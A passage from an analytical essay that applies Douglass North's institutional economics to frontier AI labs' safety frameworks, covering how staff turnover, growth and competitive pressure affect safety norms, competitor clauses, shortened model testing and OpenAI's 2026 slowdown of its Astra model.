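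Removing the pause clause may therefore have changed conduct at Anthropic even if everyone's values stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt that norms can fully replace the written policy.

The equilibrium view can become circular too. If a lab keeps an expensive promise, an economist can always say that the lab must have gained from keeping it, perhaps in reputation or staff morale. The claim is testable only if somebody estimates the gains and losses beforehand, and nobody has done this for a lab.

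Greif and Kingston regard the equilibrium approach as complementary to North's, and *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* argues that each is inadequate alone but that they work well together. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, explains that North took the rules as given and asked how people would behave under them, while the other approach treats the rules as part of a larger equilibrium. That second approach is more realistic for a lab because the company writes the framework it has to follow.

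Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, ask whether rules are too unstable a foundation for studying institutions, given that people break, interpret and revise them. This is a fair question to ask about safety frameworks, although what employees expect of each other could be just as unstable.

### Honest learning

Anthropic's own explanation is that it tried something new and learned which parts worked. North would have had some sympathy with this. He used the term adaptive efficiency for a society's ability to keep solving problems as conditions change. He argued that because nobody knows the right answers in advance, a society does best when many people can try different solutions and drop the ones that fail. Twelve developers, each experimenting with its own framework, are doing roughly what he recommended. They need to be able to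 amend those frameworks, because otherwise the industry would be stuck with guesses from 2023.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 resembles a report on an experiment. The company kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had found practical, and relied less on thresholds that had proved ambiguous. Its later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others.

But one of its main reasons for dropping the pause clause was the fear that reckless developers would overtake careful ones, which was a forecast rather than a lesson from experience.

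Adaptive efficiency also requires a way to get rid of mistakes. North mentioned competition and bankruptcy laws, which remove firms whose ideas don't work. A lab with a bad safety framework may lose nothing until somebody gets hurt, and may do better than its rivals in the meantime.

North also warned that people learn whatever their circumstances reward. A lab can sincerely conclude that a promise is hard to keep without learning whether it made anyone safer. Either that conclusion or evidence that the promise did not improve safety could lead to the same amendment, and the lab might call either one a lesson learned when it announces the change.

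A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it was learning could say in advance what evidence would make it tighten or loosen a clause. If that evidence then appeared and the lab tightened the clause in response, even to its own disadvantage, its claim to be learning honestly would be much more convincing.

### What North adds to "incentives were weak"

Much of the record can be explained simply by the fact that safety promises were a heavy burden for labs, which faced little penalty for abandoning them. This probably explains most of what happened to the pause clause, and North's distinction between rules and norms adds little to that explanation.

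North's theory is more useful where employees' incentives differ from the company's. Suppose a new policy makes it safer for testers to object, while the lab's profits, fines and reputation stay the same. If we treat the lab as a single player responding to its own incentives, we have no reason to expect compliance to improve. North thought people act on their convictions more when they have less to lose by it, so his theory predicts that compliance will improve if enough testers care about the rule.

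North's theory also predicts that if one lab copies a clause from another, the two should behave differently when their staff already expected different things of each other, even if the labs have similar finances and the same regulator. Weak incentives would not explain that difference unless "incentives" included colleagues' approval, which would make the explanation largely the same as North's. If the differences between labs disappear after controlling for money, fines and publicity, then weak incentives are the simpler explanation and a sufficient one.

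## What happens to safety practices when staff leave or the lab grows

If a lab's conduct depends on what its employees expect of each other, that conduct may change as employees leave and others arrive. Hodgson calls an institution agent-sensitive if it would work quite differently with people of another temperament, and agent-insensitive if it would work much the same whoever took part.

Driving conventions are largely agent-insensitive, since even visitors who find the local side of the road awkward keep to it. Some markets are too. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with "zero intelligence" computer traders and found that the two behaved much alike, because the market's constraints left them few alternatives.

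Cooperation among people who return favours and punish cheats is more fragile. Hodgson describes such a group gradually filling up with newcomers who cooperate with everyone. Nothing seems to change at first, but the group has lost the members who would punish a cheat, so the next cheat to arrive does well. The same could happen to a lab that replaced engineers who object to skipped tests with engineers who run their own tests but never criticise anyone.

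Hodgson thinks personalities matter more when constraints are softer. Temperament has little effect on spending when nobody can exceed the budget, but it matters a lot when people can break a rule and accept the penalty. Most of a safety framework is soft in this sense, because it relies on people to judge whether evidence is "compelling". Release software that blocks deployment of a model without a signed test report is a much harder constraint, except for whoever has permission to change its settings.

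### Tenacious norms and young companies

North's claim that norms are tenacious was about societies, which replace their members slowly. In a country with a steady population where people live to about 80, roughly one person in 80 is new each year. A company that loses and replaces a fifth of its staff every year has 16 times that rate of turnover. If it also doubles in size in a year, 60% of its employees at the end of that year will have joined during it.

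Recruits also differ from children, who spend years learning a culture they did not choose. A new engineer brings habits from earlier jobs, may get a week of training, and can quit. This makes a company's norms look much less durable than a country's, but a company can choose recruits who already share its norms.

Some norms also belong to a profession. A security engineer may have learned at university or at a previous employer that nobody should change a critical system without a second person's review. A lab that hires such engineers hardly has to teach them the norm. North's claim may therefore hold for software engineers or AI researchers as a group even if it fails for a particular lab. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI and joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work, so his standards stayed in the field.

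### Traditions in groups whose members change

To study how long a tradition outlives the people who started it, psychologists have replaced the members of small groups one at a time. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone typically said it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell put other people in groups of two to four that included confederates, who were told to say about 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, one member left and a newcomer took their place, until all the confederates had gone and the newcomers were learning from each other.

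Baum, Richerson and colleagues report in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* that the exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but shrank steadily until the estimates were back to normal. People were therefore passing on a tradition started by people they had never met. It faded without anyone arguing against it, because each newcomer could see the light and gave some weight to what they saw.

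In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan tested whether the difficulty of a tradition affects how long it lasts. Groups of three played a game in which each member privately named a number and the three numbers had to add up to a target. The researchers taught some groups an easy strategy and others a harder one that worked equally well. As new members replaced old ones, groups dropped the harder strategy within about four generations, while the easy one lasted much longer. As staff change, a lab may similarly drop a safety practice that takes a lot of effort and has no visible advantage over a quicker one, even if nobody there opposes it.

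Baum and colleagues tested traditions that affect how much group members earn. Groups of four students chose together between solving anagrams on red cards, which paid each member 10 cents, and on blue cards, which paid 25 cents but required a wait of one, two or three minutes. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a new one joined, for 10 to 15 generations. An anagram took about a minute, so red cards paid roughly 10 cents a minute, while blue cards paid 12.5 cents with the shortest wait and about 6 cents with the longest.

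With a three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, although blue always paid more immediately. Experienced members explained the choice to newcomers. With a two-minute wait, red's advantage was smaller and the tradition was less uniform, and two groups later shifted markedly towards blue. With a one-minute wait, the groups preferred blue only weakly and often changed their minds.

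A practice with a delayed benefit can survive a complete change of members if the benefit is large enough for them to notice. Safety testing is at a disadvantage because its main benefit, the absence of accidents, is hard to notice. A tester may work at a lab for five years without seeing a skipped test cause harm.

However, people may also copy more when they can't tell what works. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* reports that traditions changed more slowly when payoffs were hard to predict. Recruits who can't judge a safety test's value may likewise do what their colleagues do, which helps preserve existing practices, including bad ones. In the experiment in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, visual similarity was enough to keep people using a wasteful method that didn't work. The age of a testing procedure is therefore poor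 evidence that it catches dangerous models.

### Groups that grow

When one member of a group of four is replaced, three remain to teach the newcomer. Growth can be harder on a group because the newcomers may outnumber their teachers. Weber studied this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), using a game in which each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and everyone's pay depended on the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned 90 cents if everyone chose 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

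Parts of a lab's safety work are only as strong as the least careful team. If ten teams guard the model weights carefully and an eleventh does not, a thief can still steal the weights through the eleventh. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful if it thinks another will be careless.

Pairs of players usually choose 7, but large groups that cannot talk almost never do. In Weber's five control sessions, which began with 12 players, the lowest choice always fell to 1. In twelve other sessions, he started with two players and added the rest slowly, nearly always one at a time. In nine of these, the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, and everyone knew they had. In the other three, the newcomers came in from another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds.

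Three of the nine informed groups kept a minimum of 7 up to 12 members. Three others reached that size with a minimum of 3, 4 or 5, and the last three had collapsed to 1. All three uninformed groups had collapsed by the time they had eight members, and in each of them at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn. Slow growth alone was not enough, and even with a known history it failed a third of the time. However, the differences were only weakly significant when Weber compared whole sessions instead of individual choices.

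Weber also describes an experiment in which another participant, acting as manager, decided how fast to grow the group. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and effort fell. Two started again more slowly and succeeded.

In Weber's game, nobody gains by slacking if the others work hard. Safety work often does tempt people to slack, because a team that skips its tests saves time while the whole company bears the risk. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) used a game with that temptation, in which a small cooperative group absorbed people from a less cooperative one. Slow entry again led to more cooperation than fast entry, and left both the original members and the newcomers better off. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied a related game in which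 players could leave groups and groups could merge. Small founding groups set a norm of maximum effort and eventually won over newcomers who had doubted it.

Whether a lab is growing too fast depends on how long recruits take to learn what colleagues expect. A company that doubles in a year grows by only about 6% a month, which would be slow if recruits learned its norms in a month. If they take six months, at least 29% of the staff will still be learning at any time. The share will be much higher in a new team of mostly recruits, who may learn the company's habits from people as new as themselves.

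### Hiring, socialisation and exit

The management researchers Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a model of these processes in 1991 and later developed it into a book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*. In the book, they criticise standard accounts of company culture for looking only at socialisation, or how people learn the culture after they arrive. Their model also includes who gets hired and who leaves.

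Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they accept the culture that management wants. Recruits arrive with varying scores, which are higher on average if the company selects for fit. Managers and colleagues then shift each person's score towards their own standards, and newer employees change more easily than long-serving ones. People with low scores are more likely to leave. The simulation repeats these steps for companies with different rates of hiring, growth and turnover.

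In the simulations, many cultures settled at a steady level despite rapid growth and high turnover, which are usually thought to destroy a culture. Turnover can strengthen a culture because the people who fit worst leave first and their replacements are still impressionable. The model applies to any culture, including one that values speed over caution. If cautious people feel out of place at a lab, they will leave first, and turnover will make the lab less cautious over time.

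The results also follow partly from the assumptions. The advantage of turnover disappears if the employees who fit best are the ones rivals try hardest to hire, or the ones who resign when the company disappoints them.

### How quickly a norm thins out

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on each of these assumptions. Suppose a share *s* of a lab's staff hold a norm, such as objecting when someone skips a safety test. In one year a fraction *q* of the staff leave, headcount grows by a fraction *g*, and a share *h* of the recruits adopt the norm. If holders are no more likely to leave than anyone else, the share a year later is

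s′ = [(1 − q)s + (q + g)h] / (1 + g).

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 800 hold the norm (*s* = 0.8). A fifth of the staff leave, so 640 holders remain. If the lab doesn't grow, it hires 200 people, and with *h* = 0.3, 60 of them adopt the norm, making 700 holders among 1,000 employees, or 0.70. If the lab doubles instead, it hires 1,200 people, and 360 of them adopt the norm, making 1,000 holders among 2,000 employees, or 0.50. After three years at these rates, the share is about 0.56 without growth and 0.33 with yearly doubling.

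The gap between *s* and *h* is multiplied each year by (1 − q)/(1 + g), which is 0.8 without growth and 0.4 when the lab doubles in size each year. In both labs, the founders' norm therefore declines to *h*, the level set by the recruits. It declines faster when more staff leave or the lab grows faster.

Changing who leaves, or how recruits learn, gives different results after three years:

| Assumption | No growth | Doubling every year |
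|---|---|---|
| Holders and others leave at the same rate (20%) | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Holders leave more often (30% against 10%) | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Holders leave less often (10% against 30%) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Equal departures, but colleagues win over some recruits | 0.68 | 0.54 |

In the last row, 30% of recruits adopt the norm regardless of how many staff hold it, and each of the others adopts it with a probability equal to half the share of staff who do. When 80% of staff hold the norm, this raises *h* from 0.30 to 0.58, and *h* falls as that share falls.

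Who leaves matters a great deal in a lab of steady size but hardly at all in one that doubles every year, because recruits soon outnumber everyone else and teaching them the safety norm makes far more difference. A fast-growing lab that worries about losing its cautious staff might therefore protect the norm better by having them train recruits than by paying them to stay.

Harrison and Carroll's odd result about turnover also appears in this calculation. Suppose a lab of steady size loses 10% of the staff who hold the norm and 30% of the others each year. The share of staff who hold the norm settles at 56%. If the others' departure rate doubles to 60%, total turnover rises from about 19% to 24%, and the share who hold the norm settles at 72%.

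Recruits may also follow the majority. Suppose 90% of them adopt the norm if more than half the staff hold it, and only 10% adopt it otherwise. In a lab that doubles in size over a year, the share of staff who hold the norm will rise to 76% if it starts at 55%, but fall to 24% if it starts at 45%. Two labs with the same framework and the same growth could therefore end up with very different shares of staff who hold the norm.

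A falling share of holders affects some practices more than others. The lab that doubled every year went from 800 holders to more than 2,600, even as their share fell to a third. A practice that needs only one willing person, such as reporting a breach to a regulator, may have become more secure as the lab grew. But some people object only if they expect support. The two testers, for example, each needed a better than 40% chance that the other would speak up. If each treats the share of holders as that chance, both stop speaking up in the second year of doubling, when the share reaches 38%, even though neither has changed their mind about safety.

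### How fast labs are changing their staff

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a constant rate, about 11% leave each year at Anthropic, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. The 20% in the illustration is therefore towards the high end but realistic.

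Growth has brought many more new employees to OpenAI than turnover has. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026, slightly more than doubling each year on average. The Financial Times reported that March that it planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if nobody had left, the staff of November 2023 would have made up only 17% of the company by March 2026. With 18% leaving each year, the figure would be about 11%. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees therefore either learned recently what to expect of each other or brought those expectations from elsewhere.

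These figures cover whole companies, so they don't show whether cautious people leave sooner. SignalFire also estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as the reverse. If concern about safety drove some of those moves, they would have weakened the norm at OpenAI and strengthened it at Anthropic. But engineers also change jobs for money, interesting work or a better manager, and Anthropic was smaller and had more jobs to fill relative to its size.

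Anthropic limited who can read unredacted Risk Reports partly because of its growth. The guaranteed minimum of 200 readers is fixed, so if Anthropic keeps growing, the share of staff who can check the public version may keep falling even if the policy isn't amended again.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Leike. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned on the same day. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

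At least for the pledge, the order of events suggests that the two departures were more a result of its failure than the cause. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. If these accounts are right, the pledge failed while its strongest supporters, including one of OpenAI's founders, were still at the company, and that failure probably helped drive them out.

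The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Even if OpenAI had kept it, that fixed amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall to 2.5% after three years.

Turnover may have done more damage afterwards. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that the number of people working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one former employee's count, but if it is right, nearly half the group left within months, a rate far above the company's normal turnover.

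OpenAI closed two more teams in the following years. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team was meant to help employees and the public understand the company's mission of making such AI benefit everyone. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, as the technology newsletter Platformer first reported. Its six or seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

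A safety team's work can continue after the team is disbanded. Safety researchers who join product teams may influence more recruits than they would in a separate department, which would raise *h*. But they may also lose the leader who argued for their budget and gain managers with other priorities. To tell which happened, outsiders would have to follow the former members and their projects, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

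OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has lasted better. Aleksander Madry, who led the work on it, moved to another role in July 2024, but OpenAI published a second version in April 2025 and was still assessing models under it in 2026. One likely reason is that product teams needed an assessment to launch a model, whoever was in charge of preparing it, whereas they could launch without the Superalignment research programme. But the procedure survived better than the commitments, since OpenAI weakened, removed or moved far more of them in the second version than it strengthened.

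### What should survive a change of staff

Practices tend to last longer when people attach them to a position rather than a person. Zucker (1987) described this as a defining feature of institutionalised practices, which organisations build into structures that don't depend on particular people. Ten years earlier, she had tested a version of the idea with the same moving light that Jacobs and Campbell used. Some participants heard the exaggerated estimates from someone who seemed to be just another person. Others believed they were part of an organisation, and in some groups the person giving the estimates held the office of "Light Operator", a title that didn't make them any better at judging the light. Participants passed on the exaggeration most faithfully when it came from the holder of an office.

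Levitt and March (1988) argued in *Organizational Learning* that organisations learn by turning past experience into routines, which can survive considerable staff turnover. Routines can also outlast the reasons for them. A tester who doesn't know what a checklist is for may keep using it after models have become good enough to pass it while still being dangerous.

These findings suggest rough expectations for labs:

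| Practice | What would carry it past a change of staff | What could still end it |
|---|---|---|
| Release software that blocks untested models | The software, and engineers who maintain it | A wrong setting, or a new product that bypasses it |
| A test report that a named officer must receive | The office, the template, and teams waiting for the result | A lax successor |
| Security habits common across the profession | Universities, earlier employers and other labs | Hiring people who never learned them |
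| Delaying a launch when testers object | Recruits who have seen or heard of earlier delays | Fast hiring, or years without a delay |
| Research that one senior person protects | That person's standing with the executives | Their departure |

The first three should survive ordinary turnover better than the last two. This is an inference from students in laboratories, simulated companies and a few events at one lab, so it deserves only moderate confidence. Of the five, the software depends least on who works at the lab, but it can fail without any change of staff, as Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms did. An automated practice needs someone assigned to check that it is still running, so it still depends partly on people.

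Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer provides a small test of whether a safety role can survive a change of personnel. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, the first to hold the post, in October 2024, and the role's duties grew. However, both men were co-founders who had helped shape the policy, so the handover shows little about what would happen under an outsider with less standing or less interest in the job.

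Unwritten customs such as delaying a launch are the hardest to pass on, but Weber's results suggest that a lab could help with little effort by telling every recruit about specific times when a tester objected and managers waited. It could also let existing staff know that recruits hear these stories, because people need to expect that others will follow the custom too. The stories work only if they are true and the lab has enough of them. Newcomers also learn from bad history. In one of Weber's groups, the minimum fell by one when new members joined, and players came to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. Recruits who learn that their lab rewrote its most demanding promise may likewise expect it to rewrite the next one.

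Growth can dilute a habit of keeping quiet about problems just as it can dilute a habit of raising them. A lab that hires thousands of people who never learned to keep quiet may become easier to criticise from within.

A lab could also use a survey of what employees expect to see which norms are weakening, by comparing the answers of people hired in the past year with those of people who have been there for four. If the answers match, recruits are learning the norm, and the lab can probably keep growing without losing it. If only the longer-serving employees expect managers to listen to a tester's objection, the custom of delaying launches is likely to fade as the lab grows, and the lab would know this before a launch depended on the custom.

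## What happens to safety practices under competitive pressure

Competition can weaken a safety practice even if nobody leaves the lab or changes their mind about the practice. A three-week test may be a minor nuisance to a lab with no close rivals, but it could make the lab lose its lead once several others are about to release similar models. North wrote about what people do when they have to give up more to follow a rule or norm. Three of his ideas lead to predictions about labs, though he did not make them himself.

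### Three predictions from North

North considered changes in relative prices the most important source of institutional change. In fourteenth-century Europe, plague killed so many people that labour became scarce and land plentiful. Serfs could get better terms from their lords, and over the following centuries thousands of small changes to these agreements ended feudalism. Similarly, as a norm becomes harder to follow, people may make more exceptions until they are following a different norm.

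The relevant comparison for a lab is between what it loses by delaying a release and what it risks by going ahead. A full safety evaluation that takes six weeks uses about 12% of the time between releases if the lab releases one model a year, but about 70% if it releases one every two months. North's theory predicts that safety practices erode as labs lose more by delaying, starting with the practices that cause the longest delays. It also predicts that practices get stricter if careless testing begins to cause accidents and lawsuits, because going ahead becomes riskier.

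North's idea that people act on their convictions more when they have to give up less to do so also applies to whole societies. His largest example was slavery, which was still profitable in the United States when the Civil War began. Northern voters who owned no slaves could vote against it with little sacrifice, and North thought the outcome might have been very different if they had foreseen how much they would lose in the war. For labs, this predicts that practices requiring little sacrifice will outlast those requiring more, even when staff believe in both equally. North conceded that we seldom know how much people will give up for their convictions, so his idea can be used to rank practices by how likely they are to last, but not to predict how much sacrifice would lead a lab to abandon one.

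His third idea comes from revolutions, in which people will give up a great deal while they face a hated common enemy but become less willing once the enemy has gone. North thought that rules depending on such commitment would then be subverted, as had happened in socialist economies, and that people would return to arrangements that suited them better. If he is right, a safety rule that works only while people willingly give up money or position for it is likely to be replaced by one that suits the business. If fear of an AI disaster motivates people as a common enemy does, these rules should be strongest just after a scare and weaken as the memory fades.

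All three predictions imply that a pause clause will fail, because it causes long delays, is expensive to honour and needs commitment. If it did fail, we couldn't tell from that which prediction is right.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Some frameworks address competition explicitly, with a clause that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses work in opposite directions.

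Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and promises more in certain situations. Version 3.1 listed three, two of which concern models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In the third situation, a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Version 3.4 still makes any required delay depend on competitors.

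OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a high level of safeguards and lets the company lower it. If another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" dangerous abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own for that type of risk, subject to conditions. "High" abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" abilities create a new kind of threat.

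Google DeepMind has been vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, it wrote that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has revised the framework twice since, most recently in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), so the wording may have changed.

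| | Trigger | Effect | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful | Obliges it to delay | If it justifies going ahead by comparison with competitors: how they compare, how much this counted, the benefits, and what it did to seek regulation |
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Allows weaker safeguards, if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and they remain stronger than the competitor's | The adjustment itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
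| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Other developers not adopting similar protocols | Allows it not to adopt some of its own | None specified |

Labs know little about each other's safeguards, so it matters what their policies require when they are unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it may continue. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect because its safeguards stay in place until it has good evidence for relaxing them. Anthropic's old policy worked more like OpenAI's, as GovAI's researchers pointed out, because it began with strong safeguards and lowered them only if competitors had weaker ones.

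However, OpenAI can take competitors into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted them.

### Whether the clauses are a good idea

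The main argument for competitor clauses, which Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite, is that a lab that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. A lab six months ahead can pause for three months and still be in front, while a lab one month ahead would end up two months behind. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows this reasoning.

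The argument also assumes that the lab is more careful than its rivals, which most labs probably believe about themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He was explaining why OpenAI was tightening its safeguards, but another executive could cite the same fear as a reason to hurry.

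The clauses can also raise standards. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards because it could encourage a "race to the top", and urged other companies to make the same promise.

Critics worry more about a race toward weaker standards, in which each lab's exception triggers the next. OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). Standards could decline even if every lab wanted to be as careful as its rivals, as a simple example shows.

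Suppose two labs both have safeguards worth 80 on some scale, and each underestimates the other by 10 points because much of the other's work is secret. If the first lab lowers its safeguards to match its estimate of the second, it goes to 70. The second lab then estimates the first at 60 and drops to match, the first drops to 50, and the decline continues. Requiring each lab to stay 5 points above its estimate of the other only slows the decline, to 75, 70 and then 65. A required margin at least as large as the error prevents it. With a margin of 10, the first lab estimates the second at 70, adds 10, and stays at 80.

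OpenAI's conditions address this problem fairly well because they require both a margin and good information, but OpenAI does not say how large the margin must be. Anthropic's clause can't trigger this slide, since it only adds obligations. But the obligation to match careful competitors lapses easily, because it requires evidence that all of them are careful. If there are five competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to show that it is careful, the chance that all five can is 59%.

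No lab appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. The evidence so far is mixed on GovAI's fear that other labs would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. In Zhu's study, 78% of the traced changes in revisions completed before 2026 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share for revisions completed in 2026 was 72%, or 60% without Anthropic's rewrite. These figures do not suggest that weakening spread, but they give every clause equal weight, and one of the 2026 changes weakened Meta's response to high-risk models.

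### Reports of shortened testing

The best-documented complaints about rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

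In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. Testers got about six months with GPT-4, but some got less than a week with o3. OpenAI said automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

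Testing can get faster without getting worse, for example when a lab automates a week of clerical work. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test that lasts a few days may well miss such abilities. Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare what the short and long tests found.

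OpenAI published the second version of its framework a few days later, a coincidence The Decoder also noted. Under this version, every covered model goes through automated tests. Reaching a score set in advance suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and trials by human experts, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. If the scores stay below the set level, the group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need more study.

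OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. This is close to what North's idea about relative prices predicts. OpenAI also said that better tools had made slower methods less necessary. That explanation predicts much the same behavior, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart. If efficiency were the whole explanation, OpenAI would still order a slow study whenever the automated results were doubtful, even close to a launch.

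Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, which halved the number of required rounds but gave testers more time for each. It also let a model improve for longer before anyone had to test it. Whether this weakened testing depends on how fast the models were changing.

### Seven practices compared

The predictions are easier to assess by comparing several practices. Labs do not publish how many days each practice adds to a launch, so the ratings of delay, visibility and backing below are rough judgements.

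| Practice | Cost of delay | Visibility to outsiders | Legal or customer backing | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause clause | Very high | Medium: a stop is visible, but not whether the conditions for one were met | Weak | Anthropic dropped its general promise. OpenAI kept a narrower one and slowed work on a model |
| Numerical thresholds | Low until a model gets close | High | Weak: the law leaves the numbers to the lab | Google DeepMind and xAI removed some. Anthropic added some |
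| Scheduled evaluations | Medium, rising with faster releases | Low | Medium: California can enforce what a lab promises | Anthropic doubled the interval. OpenAI reportedly cut testing time |
| Published model reports | Low | High | Strong | Mostly continued, with some late, missing or incomplete |
| Outside testing | Medium | Medium | Some in the EU, little in the United States | OpenAI made more of it discretionary. Anthropic gave its trust power to request reviews |
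| Misuse safeguards | Medium to build, then low | Medium: outsiders can try to get round them | Strong: customers and the press notice failures | Labs kept and often strengthened them, with one long gap at Anthropic |
| Security measures | High | Low | Strong: they protect the lab's own property | Anthropic narrowed its promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI raised their standards |

The pause clause and the misuse safeguards fit the predictions best. Of all the promises in Anthropic's policy, the pause clause would have held the company back most. It had little outside backing, and it was the promise Anthropic most conspicuously gave up. Filters against dangerous requests take work to build but delay later launches very little, and Anthropic promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

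Outside testing fits North's theory reasonably well. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. In the second, it said it would work with outside testers if it judged that a release warranted testing and if testing was "available and feasible". A company in a hurry to launch can easily decide that outside testing isn't feasible. Zhu found that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

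The record on numerical thresholds is more mixed than the theory suggests. A threshold doesn't constrain a lab until a model approaches it, so we would expect labs to publish numbers readily at first and want to remove them later. Google DeepMind's deletion of its "2x" example for dangerously fast AI research could be a case of this. But Anthropic made its threshold for AI research more precise just as its models were approaching it. For example, it defined "competitive costs" for replacing its researchers with a model as costs within a factor of five.

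Security measures both tightened and loosened. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic put the narrower standard into effect later that month. North's idea about relative prices predicts this sort of erosion, though the narrower standard may also have been more realistic.

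Eleven months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. Competition can't explain both changes unless it affected the two companies differently. One possible reason for the difference is that a company of Google's size already had much of this security and could promise it at little extra expense.

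### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The hardest case for the predictions is a leading lab accepting long delays in the middle of a race. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Under its framework, the company was supposed to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the right protections were in place.

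OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's security changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other Astra experiments remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

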